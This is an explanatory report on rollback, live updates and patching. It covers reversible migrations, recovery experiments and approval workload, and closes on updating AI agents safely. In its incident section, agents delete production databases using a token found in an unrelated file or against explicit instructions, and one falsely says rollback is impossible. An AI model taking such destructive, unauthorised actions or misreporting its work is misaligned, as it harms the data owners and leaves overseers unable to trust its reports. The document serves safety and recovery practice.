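Suppose the session server has run with quotas for an hour when the operator decides to go back. This requires a reverse state transformer, which converts the new version's data back into the old form. The transformer moves the byte count from the third slot of each record back to the second, where the quota now is. If it discards the quota, the old version will run properly, but any quotas that administrators set during the hour will be missing when the operator installs a corrected version. In this case the programmer can avoid the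 loss by having the transformer put the quota in the third slot, which the old code ignores.

Some records may have no suitable form in the old version. Suppose the new version puts a session on hold when it reaches its quota and resumes it the next day, but the old version has only open and closed sessions. If the transformer opens the held session, the user can exceed the quota immediately. If it closes the session, the user loses a half-finished upload.

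A rollback without loss has to meet two conditions. Let N be the set of states that the new version can reach after the switch, and let R be the reverse transformer:

```
for every state s in N:              the old version can correctly continue from R(s)
for any two different states s, t:   R(s) and R(t) are different
```

Held sessions break the condition about continuing correctly. Discarding the quota breaks the condition about different states, because two records that differ only in their quotas, such as 500 and 800 megabytes, become identical. Many operators could accept that loss, but they should make that decision before the update.

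Right after the switch, the new version's state contains only converted old records, and a rollback can reverse the conversion. As the new version handles requests, it reaches states that no conversion would have produced. A rollback test on freshly converted data can therefore pass even if a rollback an hour later would fail. The operator should run the new version on a copy for a while before testing the rollback.

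### Snapshots and later work

A snapshot avoids the need for a reverse transformer, because the operator restores a copy made before the change. But restoring it also discards everything that happened afterwards.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) measured this loss with four small text files. An agent edited each file, someone else then made a legitimate edit, and the researchers tried to remove only the agent's changes. One method was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what.

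| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | erased the later edit | erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | stopped without restoring | stopped without restoring |
| Three-way merge | removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | stopped without restoring |

All four files gave the same results. In a similar database test, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the other user's row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have counted this as a perfect rollback.

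A guarded command is safer. If an agent raised user 7's quota from 200 to 500, the operator can undo it with:

```
set quota = 200 where user = 7 and quota = 500
```

If someone has changed the quota to 800 in the meantime, this command does nothing. Waghmare and Sufi found that such commands restored the original value if nobody had changed the row since, and otherwise left later changes in place. They also tried a common Git command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes). When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's.

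### Staged migrations, replay and compensation

An operator can also design a change so that it can be undone. paddo points out that a feature flag doesn't help if the old code reads a database column that someone has deleted. He advises adding the new column before removing the old one, and keeping both working long enough to reverse the decision.

Suppose the customer database has a column called `plan`, which is either "basic" (500 megabytes) or "premium" (1,000), and the new version replaces it with an exact quota. The operator could make the change in stages:

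1. Add a `quota` column, which the old code ignores.
2. Release code that writes both columns but still reads `plan`.
3. Fill in `quota` for existing customers and start reading it.
4. Some weeks later, stop writing `plan` and delete it.

Until the last stage, the operator can return to the old version by reading `plan` again, because it is still up to date. But if an administrator gives a customer 700 megabytes before then, neither plan matches that quota. The operator should allow only quotas of 500 or 1,000 megabytes until stage 4. This keeps the new version in states that the old version can represent, but it delays part of the new feature.

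The operator can also undo a change by replay, which means saving a snapshot before the switch, logging every request after it, and later restoring the snapshot and having the old version process those requests again. The log has to record requests, such as "send this file", because a log of memory changes would use the new version's layout. Replay keeps most of the work done since the switch, but the old version may reach different results. For example, if the new version refused an upload at 10:15, the old version would accept the request, but the client never sent the rest of the file. The operator also has to prevent the replay from resending emails.

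Databases have a more common form of replay, called point-in-time recovery. The hosting company Railway offers it for PostgreSQL. The database continuously archives a log of its changes, and the customer can restore it to any moment the archive covers. If an agent deletes a table at 14:03, the customer can restore the database to 14:02, but loses any work done after 14:02.

For effects outside the system, the usual remedy is a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, long operations split into steps that each have a compensating action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a hire car and then emails a confirmation. If a step fails, the software can cancel the earlier reservations in reverse order, although the hotel charges a fee. It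 can't unsend the email, so Atomix holds it back until the rest of the booking is final.

Delaying outside effects can also work for live updates. An operator could let an agent change quotas immediately but hold the notices to customers until the new version has run for a day. However, a delay doesn't help when the outside effect is the purpose of the change, as with an urgent payment.

### What people recovered after three deletions

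PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database in nine seconds with a single command. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, which is meant for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent responded by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data.

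Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of the host, Railway, published the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but accepts that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the command deleted the volume immediately, although a customer doing the same thing on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel.

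The volume's ordinary backups disappeared with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway kept disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data from them. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane reached Railway's chief executive. By then Crane had waited more than 30 hours, so most of the delay came from finding someone able and willing to do the restore.

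PocketOS was also lucky. *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns a customer whose volume was deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that deletion through this route was permanent. After the PocketOS recovery, another customer asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. That customer had lost a set of tables to a command run inside the database, but the volume was intact. The reply marked as the solution said Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes but not commands that a customer's own database ran. An operator therefore needs to know which kinds of deletion a backup covers. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

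The deletion of a Swedish television season in October 2026 became known as an AI accident, probably wrongly. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a newspaper's claim, from unnamed sources, that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished episodes of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The backup had also failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could remake the season. The premiere moved from November to 2027. Neither report describes what access the person responsible had. The case is still relevant to rollback because the operator didn't discover that its backup didn't work until it needed it.

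In an older case, from July 2025, the coding service Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had full access to the production database, and Lemkin's written instructions were the only safeguard. The agent then told him that rollback was impossible, but according to his posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he tried it anyway and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes.

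Replit then separated development databases from production ones. According to its current data recovery documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database, which has its own point-in-time recovery. This division is sensible because restoring a whole production database to fix a coding mistake would discard customers' work. It also makes the advice that saved Lemkin in 2025 wrong today. An operator should check the current arrangement by restoring something rather than relying on what an agent says.

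### Experiments on recovery by agents

An agent may have to recover without knowing how much of its change took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as renewing a subscription. In the main experiment, the remote service made the change but its confirmation never reached the agent. An agent that tries again may charge the customer twice.

Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could complete, they recovered correctly from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better, recovering 21.1% and 21.9% of the time with simple retries.

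The researchers also varied the moment of the fault, using these two newer models and four tasks that consisted of several steps:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with a key that identifies repeats | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

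Checking first was added late in the study, but it helped a lot. It still failed on three of the four tasks when the fault came partway through. In one, an interrupted Git operation had left a lock file behind, and in another the agent could not see a half-finished upload. An agent that loses contact during a live update is in much the same position, and has to find out which version is running before it can safely retry or roll back.

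The identifying keys helped little because only three of the 12 services in the main test used them to reject repeated requests. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services do so, the newer models' recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, even though the models hadn't changed. An operator may gain more from improving the services an agent calls than from choosing a better agent.

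Atomix also puts the safeguards outside the agent. It groups tool calls into a transaction and sorts their effects by whether software can reverse them, delay them or do neither. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on simulated retail tasks and made 30% of the tool calls fail. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no leftover damage, while most of the alternatives finished 0% to 7%. One alternative, which saved checkpoints and replayed from them, finished 16, so the two were about equal on this test.

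In another test with 1,000 emails, half of which should not have been sent, Atomix sent only the 500 valid ones. That result depends on someone having correctly labelled email as irreversible. Atomix also carries out reversible actions immediately, so other people can see and act on a reservation before the software cancels it.

Recovery works well when software can restore everything an agent changed. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose tools failed late in a task. Returning the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn let them complete 27 to 29 of 30 goals. Rollback can also be fast. *Cordon* (2026), another transaction system for agents, had a median rollback time of about four milliseconds in 15 trials. STRATUS, which also benefited from undoing failed repairs, allowed only actions that it could reverse.

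### Sorting changes in advance

An operator can decide how much freedom to give an agent by classifying changes before any of them happen. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes. In their scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. The classes and rules below are theirs, with examples for the session server:

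| Class | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | reading the session table | act |
| Restorable | adding an empty quota column that no program uses yet | act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | giving a customer a larger quota for a day, at a known cost in traffic | ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | deleting a volume that only the host can restore | ask each time |
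| Irreversible | deleting the only copy of the old `plan` column, or emailing every customer | never act alone |

The PocketOS deletion was hard to recover, even though all the data came back, because Crane couldn't restore it himself.

A change belongs in the class of its worst effect, and the agent should treat any unclassified tool as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* instead proposes scoring a whole task from 0 to 1 before it starts, based on its tools. This may help with planning, but a task with a good score could still include one step in a hundred that deletes the only copy of a database. *POLAR* (2026) automates more of the judgement by searching for a sequence of calls that would reverse the agent's action. It gives no credit for reversing an action that uses up a resource or has effects outside the system.

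The classifications are less certain than they look in the table. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI help, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and chose a more severe class for 67. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change. An operator can settle many of these by making the change on a copy of the real system, adding other people's edits, and then trying the rollback.

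A change can also move to a worse class over time. Adding quotas to the session server is restorable while the server only converts old records. Once the server has put a session on hold or turned away a customer, the operator can at best compensate for the effects. The new version could therefore calculate quotas for a day without enforcing them, then wait for a person's approval before it holds the first session.

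## Whether there is time for testing and approval

An operator who calculates quotas for a day before enforcing them loses almost nothing by waiting. Waiting is riskier when the change closes a security hole, because attackers can use the hole while the operator tests the fix or looks for someone to approve it. Many organisations rushed out patches in autumn 2026 for this reason, and officials and a bank's chief executive blamed the rush for some of that November's outages. How much checking an agent's change should get depends partly on whether a delay or a faulty change is the greater danger.

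### How a patch helps attackers

A published patch shows attackers where a security hole was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, much as Ksplice does to build a live patch. If a new version of a file server rejects file names longer than 255 characters, an attacker can send a longer name to servers that still run the old version and see what breaks.

An AI framework turned security patches into exploits with no person involved, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). It then used the exploits in attacks, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). One framework doesn't show how many patches attackers can exploit this way, or how soon after a patch is published. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in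 the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that act on their own.

Defenders are much slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already using. A week of testing is a small part of that, and fixes probably spend much of the rest in a queue. A team that can test 100 fixes a week but receives 120 will have 200 waiting after ten weeks. Each new fix will then wait two weeks before testing starts.

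Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes several people who describe such a queue. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some recent outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers quickly exploit known flaws. He expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. If he is right, the pressure to update quickly is temporary, but it could last much longer if new software keeps adding flaws.

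Rushing fixes can also add to the backlog. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, relays a complaint from Artem Tashkinov that Linux versions 7.0.4, 7.0.5 and 7.0.7 came out within days of each other, partly to repair incomplete fixes and newly broken features. An incomplete fix is particularly unhelpful because it shows attackers where to look without removing the vulnerability.

### The outages of November 2026

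*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, among others. The Trump administration saw no sign that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. Named officials and executives linked only some of them to security patching.

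The clearest case is the NSA, whose internal network for classified messages went down on 17 November. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after this patching. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled maintenance. Both accounts could be true, because maintenance often includes patching.

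A live patch might have avoided this failure, or only postponed it until the next restart, when fewer people would remember the patch.

The evidence about the banks is more mixed. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the same week as the NSA. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the banking and NSA outages. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed real-time security patching. But JPMorgan attributed its outage to a software bug that affected its internal hardware. A patch could have introduced the bug, though the bank didn't mention one in its explanation.

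The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA told Congress AI-driven patches were responsible. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, treated this as an admission. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check from 18 November, called the claim misleading because it relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations. Clayton and Moynihan have supported parts of the story under their own names, so the patching explanation now looks stronger than Crosscheck judged, at least for the NSA and Bank of America.

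The month's other large outages had different or vaguer explanations:

| Outage | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | the dormant bug in July's gateway update |
| FAA, 13 November | a network malfunction, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours |
| Apple, 17 November | an internal update, of unspecified purpose |
| Marriott, 17 November | a technical issue |

None of this shows the hurry was a mistake. Judging that would require knowing how many patches the same organisations installed without trouble and how many attacks those patches prevented. The outages are also weak evidence of how well agents apply patches, because Clayton and Warner's office blamed patching in general and didn't accuse an agent of acting alone.

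Steinhauer defends the hurry by comparing it to bridge repair. Closing a cracked bridge disrupts traffic, but a collapse would be worse. This is a good argument for accepting some disruption, but the banks' customers had no warning, while drivers are told about a planned closure in advance and can choose another route.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The worst known accident of this kind happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to its Falcon software, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. The update was a data file describing new signs of an attack. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but it sent these data files to all customers at once so that Falcon could detect new attacks quickly.

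The file made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of 20. Reading past the end of the list crashed the kernel, and the whole machine with it. CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such files, but an error in the checker let this one through. Earlier files had never made Falcon look at the 21st item, so they hadn't revealed the fault.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

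A short canary release would have prevented most of the damage, because the fault crashed nearly every machine that loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 100 machines and waited ten minutes, its engineers would almost certainly have noticed the crashes, and the wait would have delayed customers' protection by only ten minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over them.

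### A week of testing in numbers

An operator can compare the two dangers by estimating the expected loss from each, which is the chance of a bad event multiplied by its cost. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a security hole gives attackers a 0.5% chance of success each day, and a successful attack costs 10 units. The operator can install the patch now or test it for seven days first:

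```
chance of an attack in 7 days    = 1 - 0.995^7    = about 0.0345
expected loss from waiting       = 0.0345 × 10    = about 0.345
```

Installing the patch now adds a 5% chance of an outage that testing would have prevented, while testing first has an expected loss of about 0.345 units from the delay. If the outage causes a loss of 4 units, the expected loss from patching now is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, and the operator should patch now. If it causes a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 0.50, and the operator should test first. The two choices are equal when the outage causes a loss of about 6.9 units.

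There are usually options in between. Suppose one day of testing would reduce the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%, because most serious faults appear quickly:

| Choice | Expected loss if an outage costs 4 | Expected loss if an outage costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Test for one day | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Test for seven days | 0.345 | 0.345 |

One day is the best choice in both columns. This result depends on the invented figures, but the reason for it is quite general. The risk of an attack grows by about the same amount each day, while the first day of testing normally finds more faults than the seventh.

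The best choice changes if attackers have a working exploit. If they have a 2% chance of success each day, waiting a week has an expected loss of about 1.3 units. Testing for one day has an expected loss of 0.24 units if an outage counts as a loss of 4, so installing at once is slightly better. If an outage counts as a loss of 10, testing for a day is still worthwhile, with an expected loss of 0.30 units compared with 0.50 for installing at once.

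A temporary protection, such as one of Shirudo's shields, can make waiting safer. If a shield blocks nine attacks in ten, the daily risk falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and a week's wait has an expected loss of 0.035, plus the expected loss from any problems the shield causes. Gradual release lowers the expected loss from an outage.

The calculation also assumes that the patch closes the hole. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it doesn't, roughly the share of patches in *PatchBench* that stopped a known crash but failed a stricter check. Installing it immediately then leaves 40% of the week's attack risk in place. If an outage counts as a loss of 4 units, the expected loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.34, almost the same as for waiting, so there is much less reason to hurry if nobody has checked that the patch works.

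The amount of harm is the hardest number to estimate. An outage usually ends within hours or days, whereas nobody can take back stolen customer records, but an outage at a hospital could kill patients. The operator may also bear only a small part of the harm in either case, which is a reason not to decide based on the operator's losses alone.

### How large vendors fix urgent flaws

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) surveys the emergency methods of large software vendors. Silvanovich works for Project Zero, a Google team that finds security flaws and reports them to vendors. She divides patching into six stages: assessing the report, writing the patch, testing it, getting any approval that business partners require, delivering it to users, and activating it, which may take a restart.

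In an emergency, vendors usually assess the problem and write the patch quickly because they give this work priority, and their agreements with partners normally allow exceptions. Testing and delivery take most of the time, so an agent that writes patches faster may do little to speed up an urgent fix.

How much testing a vendor can safely skip depends on what a bad update would do. If an update stops a phone app from opening, users can install the next version from an app store, and a remote server usually still has their data. If an update makes the phone itself unusable, someone has to return it for repair. Silvanovich adds that users who lose a feature to a security update become less willing to install the next one, so a hasty fix can delay later ones.

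Delivering a patch also takes time. Many devices check for updates at fixed intervals, so a device that checks once a day may receive an urgent patch almost a day late. A vendor can instead push updates to devices, but this takes more infrastructure, and updating everyone at once can overload it. Users also delay updates by putting off restarts.

Feature flags avoid much of this delay. In 2019, a flaw in Apple's FaceTime let callers eavesdrop on people who hadn't answered, and Apple used a flag to turn off group calls. Several vendors can similarly disable some of the components that decode audio and video, and use others instead. These components are attractive to attackers because some of them process incoming data before the user has clicked anything.

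The main advantage of flags is that the vendor can test the software with each flag on and off before any emergency, so an urgent change doesn't involve new code. The message that changes a flag is also very small, so it reaches users quickly.

Testing in advance works best if the vendor changes only one flag at a time. Twenty on/off flags have more than a million combinations (2^20), and nobody will have tested them all. An agent that responds to an attack by turning off five components at once may put the software in a state that no one has tried.

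Turning off a component can also take away a feature. Meta keeps a fallback for its video-calling library, WebRTC, by building two versions into the same program. A flag sets which one runs, so Meta can release a new version with less testing and quickly return users to the old one if it causes problems. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could also include two different libraries that do the same job, since an attack on one would probably not work on the other. The vendor would need to test both, but could do so in advance.

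The session server could use this method to switch between two programs that read incoming files, but the operator would still have to decide how to handle transfers already in progress.

Silvanovich describes these methods as ways to fix small numbers of flaws quickly, so they may not work as well for the autumn's backlog. If a team treats 100 patches a week as emergencies, it has to build and test a fallback for each affected component, and the engineers who would do that are already short of time.

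### Whether people can approve so many changes

A single approval takes little time. With the invented numbers above, waiting an hour for a signature would add only about 0.002 to the expected loss. Attention is the harder problem, because one person can't carefully examine hundreds of changes a day.

Experts in the AI Cyber Challenge study checked 53 patches in a person-week. At that rate, 100 patches a day would keep nine or ten reviewers busy. Some organisations can afford this. Bank of America temporarily added 1,000 contractors to its 3,000 existing staff to work through flaws that AI had found, according to *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026). Moynihan said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but this included work on anti-money-laundering controls. The bank still had an outage in November, so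 extra staff may not be enough, although there could have been more outages without them.

Other teams seem to review less. paddo cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which showed a 31.3% rise in changes merged without any review. The starting level isn't stated, so the data don't show what share of changes go unreviewed. He also cites a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, in which 94% rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review, but 78% reported more production incidents that they traced to AI-written code. As paddo points out, neither source connects a particular review with a later failure, but the survey is consistent with reviewers approving code that looks good and fails later.

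Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Critics of human approval take such figures as evidence that people click "approve" without thinking, but the approval rate would also be high if most of the requests were harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two approvers each accept 930. The careful approver refuses 18 of the harmful requests and 52 harmless ones. The careless approver refuses 70 at random, which on average stops only one or two of the harmful requests. An operator can't tell them apart by their approval rates, which are identical, but could add some deliberately harmful requests on a test system and count how many are approved.

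Even an attentive approver may lack the information they need. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Better tools could help, for example by listing the services that depend on the patched component and the results of a trial restart. Without that information, a second approver would probably make the same mistake as the first.

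The usual reply to the rubber-stamp objection is to require human approval only for risky classes of change. If 95 of an agent's 100 daily changes fall within limits that a person has already approved, someone has to examine only the other five. At half an hour each, one engineer could review them in two and a half hours. Experienced users of coding agents seem to be moving in this direction. Another Anthropic study found that they let Claude Code act without asking in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often.

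This reply is persuasive only if the operator can recognise risky changes beforehand. The NSA's failure suggests that this is difficult, because a standard patch for a common programming language would look routine in most lists of changes. The risk came partly from where the patch was installed. An operator could reasonably let an agent install that patch on one of 50 identical web servers and continue to the others if that server restarts properly. On a network with no substitute, a person should first see evidence that the system will restart.

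## When the software being changed is another AI agent

Operators also have to decide when an agent may change another agent, or itself. Suppose an operations agent looks after the session servers described earlier. It is halfway through raising some customers' quotas and is waiting for a testing agent to replay yesterday's traffic when a maintenance agent proposes a new prompt for the operations agent. Applying the prompt now would be a live update, with the usual three parts: new content, existing state and a time to switch. But much of the state is ordinary text, and most of the agent's behaviour comes from weights, which engineers cannot read the way they read code.

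### What can change in a running agent

| Part | State in progress | What a check can establish | What rollback restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a conversation written under the old instructions | which text the model received | the text, but not what the agent has done since |
| Memory | entries the agent has already read into its conversation | who wrote each entry | the entries, but not conclusions the agent drew from them |
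| Tools | unfinished calls, and tool descriptions the model has read | whether the tool passes ordinary software tests | the tool, but not the effects of its calls |
| Permissions | half-finished tasks, and copies of credentials | whether the new list allows anything the old one didn't | the limits, but not the secrecy of data the agent has read |
| Weights | a half-written response | whether the file is the one somebody approved | the old model, but not what the new one wrote to memory |

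A new prompt can make an agent misunderstand its own notes. It can't make the agent read the wrong slot of a record, because text has no fixed layout. But suppose the old prompt told the agent to write quotas in megabytes and the new one tells it to use gigabytes. If the agent then follows a note from before the switch that reads "raise user 7 to 500", it will set a quota a thousand times too large without anything crashing.

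Changes to memory can take effect later than the operator expects. Deleting a false entry from storage doesn't remove it from a conversation in which the agent has already read it. The agent may also have written other entries based on it. If the agent read that customer 12 had an unlimited plan and then wrote a note to skip customer 12 in quota reviews, deleting the false entry leaves the note in place. The operator could find such notes more easily if the software recorded which entries the agent had read before writing each new one.

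An agent's tools are ordinary code, so ordinary tests work well on them. The danger is that the model may have read a tool's description before the tool changed. For example, if the number in a `set_quota` call used to be the new total and is now the increase, an agent that wants a total of 500 will add 500 to the existing quota. A type check won't catch this because both versions accept a number. It is safer to give the changed tool a new name and keep the old one until every conversation that mentions it has ended.

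Permissions are the easiest part to verify, because a short program can compare two lists. L3M makes this comparison whenever one agent creates another, and Eisenach and colleagues say that an agent can never write its own grant. But even reducing permissions can do harm in the middle of a task. If the operations agent loses write access after changing half of the quotas, it can't finish the job or undo it.

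A model writes its response in small pieces, and the server saves intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each piece. Those results depend on the model's weights. If the weights change partway through a response, the server has to either recompute the results or use the new weights with results from the old ones. The natural time to update the weights is therefore between responses, although the agent may still be in the middle of a task.

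### Waiting for quiescence

A more careful approach is to change the agent only when it has no unfinished interactions with anyone else. *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) develops this idea for systems of many communicating programs, and *A Hierarchic Architecture Model for Dynamic Reconfiguration* (Wermelinger, 1997) describes Kramer and Magee's method in detail.

In their model, components exchange messages in transactions. One component starts each transaction, which ends within a limited time, and that component is always notified that it has ended. A component is passive if all the transactions it started have ended and it will start no more. It must still answer other components' requests, or they could wait forever and never become passive themselves.

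A component is quiescent if it is passive and has no request to answer. A safe change requires both conditions because another component may send a request during the switch. For a component to be quiescent, every component that could send it a request has to be passive too.

Some requests lead to others. Wermelinger gave the example of clients that reach a server through intermediaries and a manager. If a passive intermediary couldn't contact the manager, a client's request would never finish. Kramer and Magee therefore allowed a passive component to start a transaction if it needs one to complete somebody else's. The conditions become:

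```
passive(X):    X has no unfinished transaction of its own and starts none,
               except those it needs to complete another component's request
quiescent(X):  X is passive, and so is every component
               whose requests can lead to X, directly or through others
```

This exception also matters when two components depend on each other's answers, as agents that work together often do, because without it neither could safely stop first.

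Suppose a support agent passes customers' requests to a coordinator, which gives tasks to the operations agent. The testing agent only answers questions. To change the operations agent's prompt, the operator's software would:

1. Tell the support agent, the coordinator and the operations agent to start no new work of their own. The testing agent can carry on, because it never sends the operations agent a request.
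2. Wait for the test result. The operations agent may ask the testing agent further questions if it needs the answers to finish the quota change.
3. Wait while the operations agent reports to the coordinator, which replies to the support agent.
4. Change the prompt once all three have confirmed that they are passive, then let them resume.

This can stop a lot of work for one small change. In Wermelinger's example, replacing the server required all six components to become passive. He preferred another published method, which would stop only the server and its manager and queue new requests. The software that runs a team of agents could hold messages in the same way, as long as the new version of an agent understands requests written for the old one.

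Agents often break the model's assumptions. A customer may take a week to answer an email, or never answer. Confirmations can also get lost, as in the UndoBench experiments. An agent with an email account can start an exchange with almost anyone. Quiescence is therefore practical mainly when all of an agent's messages pass through software the operator controls and each exchange has a deadline. If an exchange misses its deadline, the old version can finish its task while the new one takes new tasks, as in Anthropic's research system.

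A quiescent agent may still have promises to keep. Suppose the operations agent told the coordinator that it would check user 7's quota again on Monday. Their exchange is over, but the new version still has to make the check. The operator should have the agent list such promises before the switch, then test whether the new version acts on the list.

### The Gödel machine's standard of proof

Changing an agent at a safe moment doesn't ensure that the new version is better than the old one. The strictest standard for accepting a new version comes from the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

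The machine starts with axioms that describe its own code, its hardware, its environment and its utility, which is the score that its designers want it to maximise. While one part of the machine works on its ordinary task, another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has proved that:

```
expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search
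```

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding something better later, so a rewrite that slightly improves the machine may fail the test if it would make a much larger improvement harder to find.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents appeared, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine dropped the requirement for proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) explains why proof is difficult here. The effect of giving a coding agent a new testing tool, for example, depends on how the model was trained and what task it has, and a tool designed for one setting may confuse it in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will respond to such a change.

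As with any proof, the specification can be wrong. If the designers reward finished tasks but not honesty, the machine could prove that a dishonest rewrite is beneficial.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's standard of test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes based on test results. It began with one simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent could change only the code around the model.

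In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system then tested the new agent on coding problems and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if its score had fallen.

| Model and test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
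|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 33.0% |

In each of the top two rows, the agents evolved using the model and test listed. For the bottom two, the researchers gave the best agent from the SWE-bench run a different model. These models are old, but the gains carried over to models the search had never used, which suggests that the changes were real improvements. The changes included replacing specific text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

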